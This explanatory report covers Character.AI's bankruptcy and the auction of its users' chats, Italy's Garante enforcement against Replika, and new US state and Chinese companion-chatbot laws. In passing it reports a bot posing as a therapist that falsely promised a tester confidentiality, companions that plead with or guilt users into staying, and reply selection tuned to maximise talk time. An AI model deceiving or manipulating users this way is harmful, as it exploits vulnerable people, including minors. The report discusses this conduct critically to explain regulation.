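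Character.AI most likely went bankrupt because high running costs made it dependent on outside money and the litigation then scared away potential funders. It still had $59.4 million when it entered bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). That was enough to cover about seven months of losses at the August rate.

### Disney takes the staff, and the chats go to auction

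In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a legal demand to stop using Disney characters. A year later, it agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. Disney paid $7.5 million of that before the bankruptcy and hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees, as well as its previous chief executive. As in Google's 2024 deal, the larger company got staff and know-how but not the app.

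The company was selling the app together with its users' conversations. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to attach nine conditions to any transfer of the platform and its data. According to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026), the standard contract the company then offered to bidders included none of them. The states also worried that a new owner could reverse the limits on minors, which Character.AI had adopted voluntarily.

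On November 14 the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated in Delaware the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell the data.

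By late November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, opposed the sale. It covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged. The attorneys general argued that state law bars the company from selling such data, above all sensitive chats and those people wrote as minors. Character.AI had told users that it did not sell their personal information. Its characters sometimes made stronger promises, and *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes one posing as a therapist that assured a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

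Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and the investment fund Octave Fund I is behind it, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and promises that no under-18s' accounts or associated data will transfer.

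The company's defence has some merit. Deleting everything would erase history that someone who has talked to the same character for two years may want to keep. The promise about minors is also a real concession, made after the attorneys general objected. But it covers only the accounts of people who are under 18, so it may not protect what a 19-year-old wrote at 15, and it can't protect children whom the company has mistaken for adults.

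The sale also includes the AI models. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them, because the company may have had no right to collect some of the data. If children's conversations helped to train a model, withholding their chat logs from the buyer would not remove what the model had learned from them.

As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved either sale. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hold hearings on both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around December 31.

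## What regulators and new laws require

On February 2, 2023, twenty months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Replika can't answer a message without processing it, so the order amounted to a ban. That month, Luka blocked Italian users and removed erotic role-play from the app.

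### Why Italy used privacy law

Italy had no law on companion chatbots, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied there. The GDPR covers companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, and it lets a regulator halt the use of data before it finishes investigating. The Garante explains its reasons in *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that ended the investigation. The two main findings concern what Luka was doing on the day of the block.

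Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data. The GDPR offers six, including consent, a contract with the user and the company's legitimate interests. A company must choose one for each use before it starts, and tell users which one. Luka's privacy policy mentioned consent and providing the service only in general terms, and it gave no basis for using data to develop its language model. Luka later told the Garante that it relied on its contract with users for the conversations and on legitimate interests for developing the model. But the assessment it sent as evidence was undated and unsigned, so it couldn't prove that Luka had decided this before the block.

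The Garante also found that Luka did not verify ages. The company said Replika was for adults, but the sign-up form asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block users who said they were children. The Garante treated this as a data protection problem, reasoning that a service for adults does not need children's data and that Luka was therefore collecting more than it needed.

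This approach protects adults' data but hardly addresses companions that plead with them not to leave.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they register
- put an age gate on every registration page
- add a cooling-off period, so that a child whom the app turns away can't immediately enter a different birthday
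- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data, or object to its use
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

Luka said it had met all six. When the Garante checked the age controls again for its 2025 decision, it found that a child could get past the 24-hour cooling-off period with a private browser window and a made-up email address. A user who had lied about their age to register could then enter their real birthday in their profile and keep using the app. The language check reacted only when someone said unambiguously that they were under 18.

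The Garante gave Luka thirty days to fix the remaining problems and fined it €5 million. The amount appears in the press release, Garante privacy's *AI*, but not in the published decision, because Italian practice is to withhold that part during an appeal. The Garante's website still lists Luka's appeal as pending. Luka had the chance to answer the formal charges and ask for a hearing in 2024, but did neither.

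The Garante opened a second inquiry, into how Luka develops and trains the model behind Replika. It asked what kinds of data Luka uses, how it assesses the risks and whether it anonymises the data. Luka had already said that it trains on users' reactions, ratings and snippets of conversation, after removing names and other identifiers and shuffling the snippets. The second inquiry may matter more to other companies than the fine does, because the first decision left open whether a companion company may lawfully train on its users' chats.

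### Could the OpenAI ruling help Luka?

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 on similar grounds, including the lack of age verification for ChatGPT. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It ruled that the Garante was no longer the right authority to punish the company.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data use. OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, after Italy's Garante had started its case but before it issued the fine. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland at that point. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were already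 over, but the court found no legal basis for treating them differently from ongoing ones.

Luka made a similar argument in May 2023, telling the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands where some employees helped make decisions about data. The Garante rejected this because Luka gave no company name, address or registration document, and Luka's terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The OpenAI ruling therefore helps Luka only if it can prove in court that it had a qualifying Dutch establishment before April 10, 2025. Opening an office now wouldn't help it contest the fine, because the Rome court treated a regulator's final decision as the cut-off.

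If the second inquiry is still open when Luka sets up a recognised EU office, however, the same reasoning would require the Garante to hand it over to a new lead regulator. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, warns that this regulator may be unable to punish conduct that ended before the company had an office in its country, which would leave nobody able to act. Under the Rome ruling, a company could then escape punishment for its launch by opening an office before it is first fined.

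### What California's SB 243 requires

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, a California law written for companion apps. Its text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions.

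The law's definition depends on what a system can do, whereas Australia's regulator looks at how a company markets it. ChatGPT could therefore meet the law's definition even though OpenAI sells it as an assistant. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

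The company must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details online.

Stricter rules apply when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must always disclose that the user is talking to AI, and at least every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break. Character.AI's chief executive put average use at two hours a day, so a teenager who uses the app for that long might never see the reminder.

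SB 243 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a user they know is a minor, or from directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It does not ban romance with minors, though some summaries say it does, so a character may still tell a 14-year-old that it loves her. Limiting the rule to known minors also weakens the protection, because the law does not require companies to check anyone's age.

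From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The reports won't include what happened to users after the referral, and a rising number could mean either that more users were in distress or that the company got better at noticing.

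SB 243 includes a private right of action, so injured people can sue without waiting for the government. They can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The law doesn't say whether each missed reminder is a separate violation. If it is, 30 missed reminders could cost a company $30,000 for one user. The user would still have to show that the violation injured them, but wouldn't have to prove that the whole product was defective, which is what Garcia set out to do.

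An earlier draft would also have required regular outside audits and banned reward systems that give users something at unpredictable intervals to keep them coming back. Legislators removed both provisions before the final vote, leaving a law mostly about warnings and crisis referrals. The law would not stop a company from choosing replies by how long they keep people talking, as Chai did.

California has since restored part of what it cut. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The same package limits children's chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

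### From warnings to design rules

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, before California's. It requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but has no extra rules for minors. Later laws have moved towards regulating how chatbots behave.

| Law | In force | Reminders | Additional rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | Every three hours, all users | None |
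| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Every three hours, known minors | Limits on sexually explicit content |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Every three hours; hourly for minors | Limits on sexual content and manipulative engagement |
| New York, second law | January 2027 | First law still applies | Ban on a dozen "unsafe" features |

Washington's restrictions on manipulative engagement most closely match the behaviour De Freitas and colleagues tested. They cover a companion that acts lonely or guilty when a minor tries to leave, and one that imitates a romantic partner. The state also requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Several other states require this only for minors, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

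New York's second law, signed on October 28, 2026, is stricter. A companion may not suggest to users under 18 that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with them. The law also prohibits flattery, sexually explicit material and encouraging secrecy. The attorney general can sue, and a court could order the company to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data, a notable remedy after the dispute over Character.AI's chat logs.

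Other states regulate these products differently. Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee it engaging in certain harmful interactions, which puts the burden on the company before launch. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia's duty is narrower and depends on the risk of sexually explicit content. Oregon requires clinical expertise to inform the response to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis number. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, name Hawaii as the only other state whose law refers even indirectly to clinical practice, because it requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but SB 243 contains the same requirement.

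The number of states with such laws depends on which laws are included. Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states on September 1, 2026. Laws were already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and laws in the other nine (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) start in 2027. New York's second law doesn't change the total because each state is counted once.

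Twelve is the better count of states with laws specifically about companions, but other lists use broader definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) includes New Hampshire, Utah and Maine among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2025. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* includes Tennessee, which made it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Adding these four states and the four that regulate AI in mental health care (Nevada, Illinois, Delaware and Vermont) brings the total to 20.

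More laws will probably follow. State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Earlier in the year, Democrats had introduced 53% of the bills the forum was tracking and Republicans 46%.

### Federal and Chinese rules

The US government has done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and protect minors. The commission used its power to gather information for a study, so the orders impose no new safety rules and don't accuse any company of breaking the law.

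An early version of the forum's tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026), listed three federal proposals. The best-known federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. In late October 2026, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Trump had warned states not to regulate it themselves.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatens suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor uses a service for emotional companionship. The rules would apply to Xingye, MiniMax's Chinese companion app, and would require more of companies than SB 243 does.

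### The arguments over regulation

Courts have yet to test the American laws on the free speech question that the Garcia settlement left open. A required notice is easier to defend than a ban on what a character may say, because it only adds a fact. New York's second law is therefore more open to challenge than SB 243. Its supporters can cite the distinction that the judge in Garcia's case drew between an app's design and the ideas its characters express. That defence works better for a rule against characters pleading for attention than for one against characters claiming to have opinions. California's legislators prepared for a challenge by adding a clause that keeps the rest of SB 243 in force if a court strikes down part of it.

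Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Suppose a chatbot playing Bogdan, the night porter, tells a 15-year-old that he is fed up with the boiler. Bogdan and his grievance are fictional, but a cautious lawyer might see a chatbot claiming to have emotions. Companies may respond by making characters duller for teenagers or shutting teenagers out. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, calls the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Its breadth is part of the appeal, because companies could get around a narrow list by finding techniques it didn't cover.

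McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would be large, since far more American teenagers use ChatGPT than Character.AI. Five of the 12 state laws avoid this by covering chatbots that simulate human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws that don't depend on how a companion is defined.

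Age checks involve a harder trade-off between protecting children and protecting privacy. To keep children out reliably, a company may have to ask adults for an identity document or a face scan, or analyse everyone's private conversations for signs of youth. The company then holds more sensitive data that could be stolen or sold, and Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that a company in financial trouble may not keep its promises about data. Supporters of stricter checks answer that asking for a birthday barely works, as the Garante found when it tested Replika. The Garante also rejected the idea that companies can wait for a perfect method. The least bad option is probably a check that confirms only whether someone is over 18 and then deletes the evidence.

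The case for reminders is weaker, because the people who mourned their Replika companions in 2023 generally already knew they were talking to software. A notice could still help a young child or a confused user, and a suggested break interrupts a long session even if the user learns nothing from it. Reminders are also cheap and easy to enforce, which helps explain why legislators like them. Companies could test their value by randomly varying the timing and wording and measuring whether people stop, sleep or come back more distressed. The reports SB 243 requires would not include that information.
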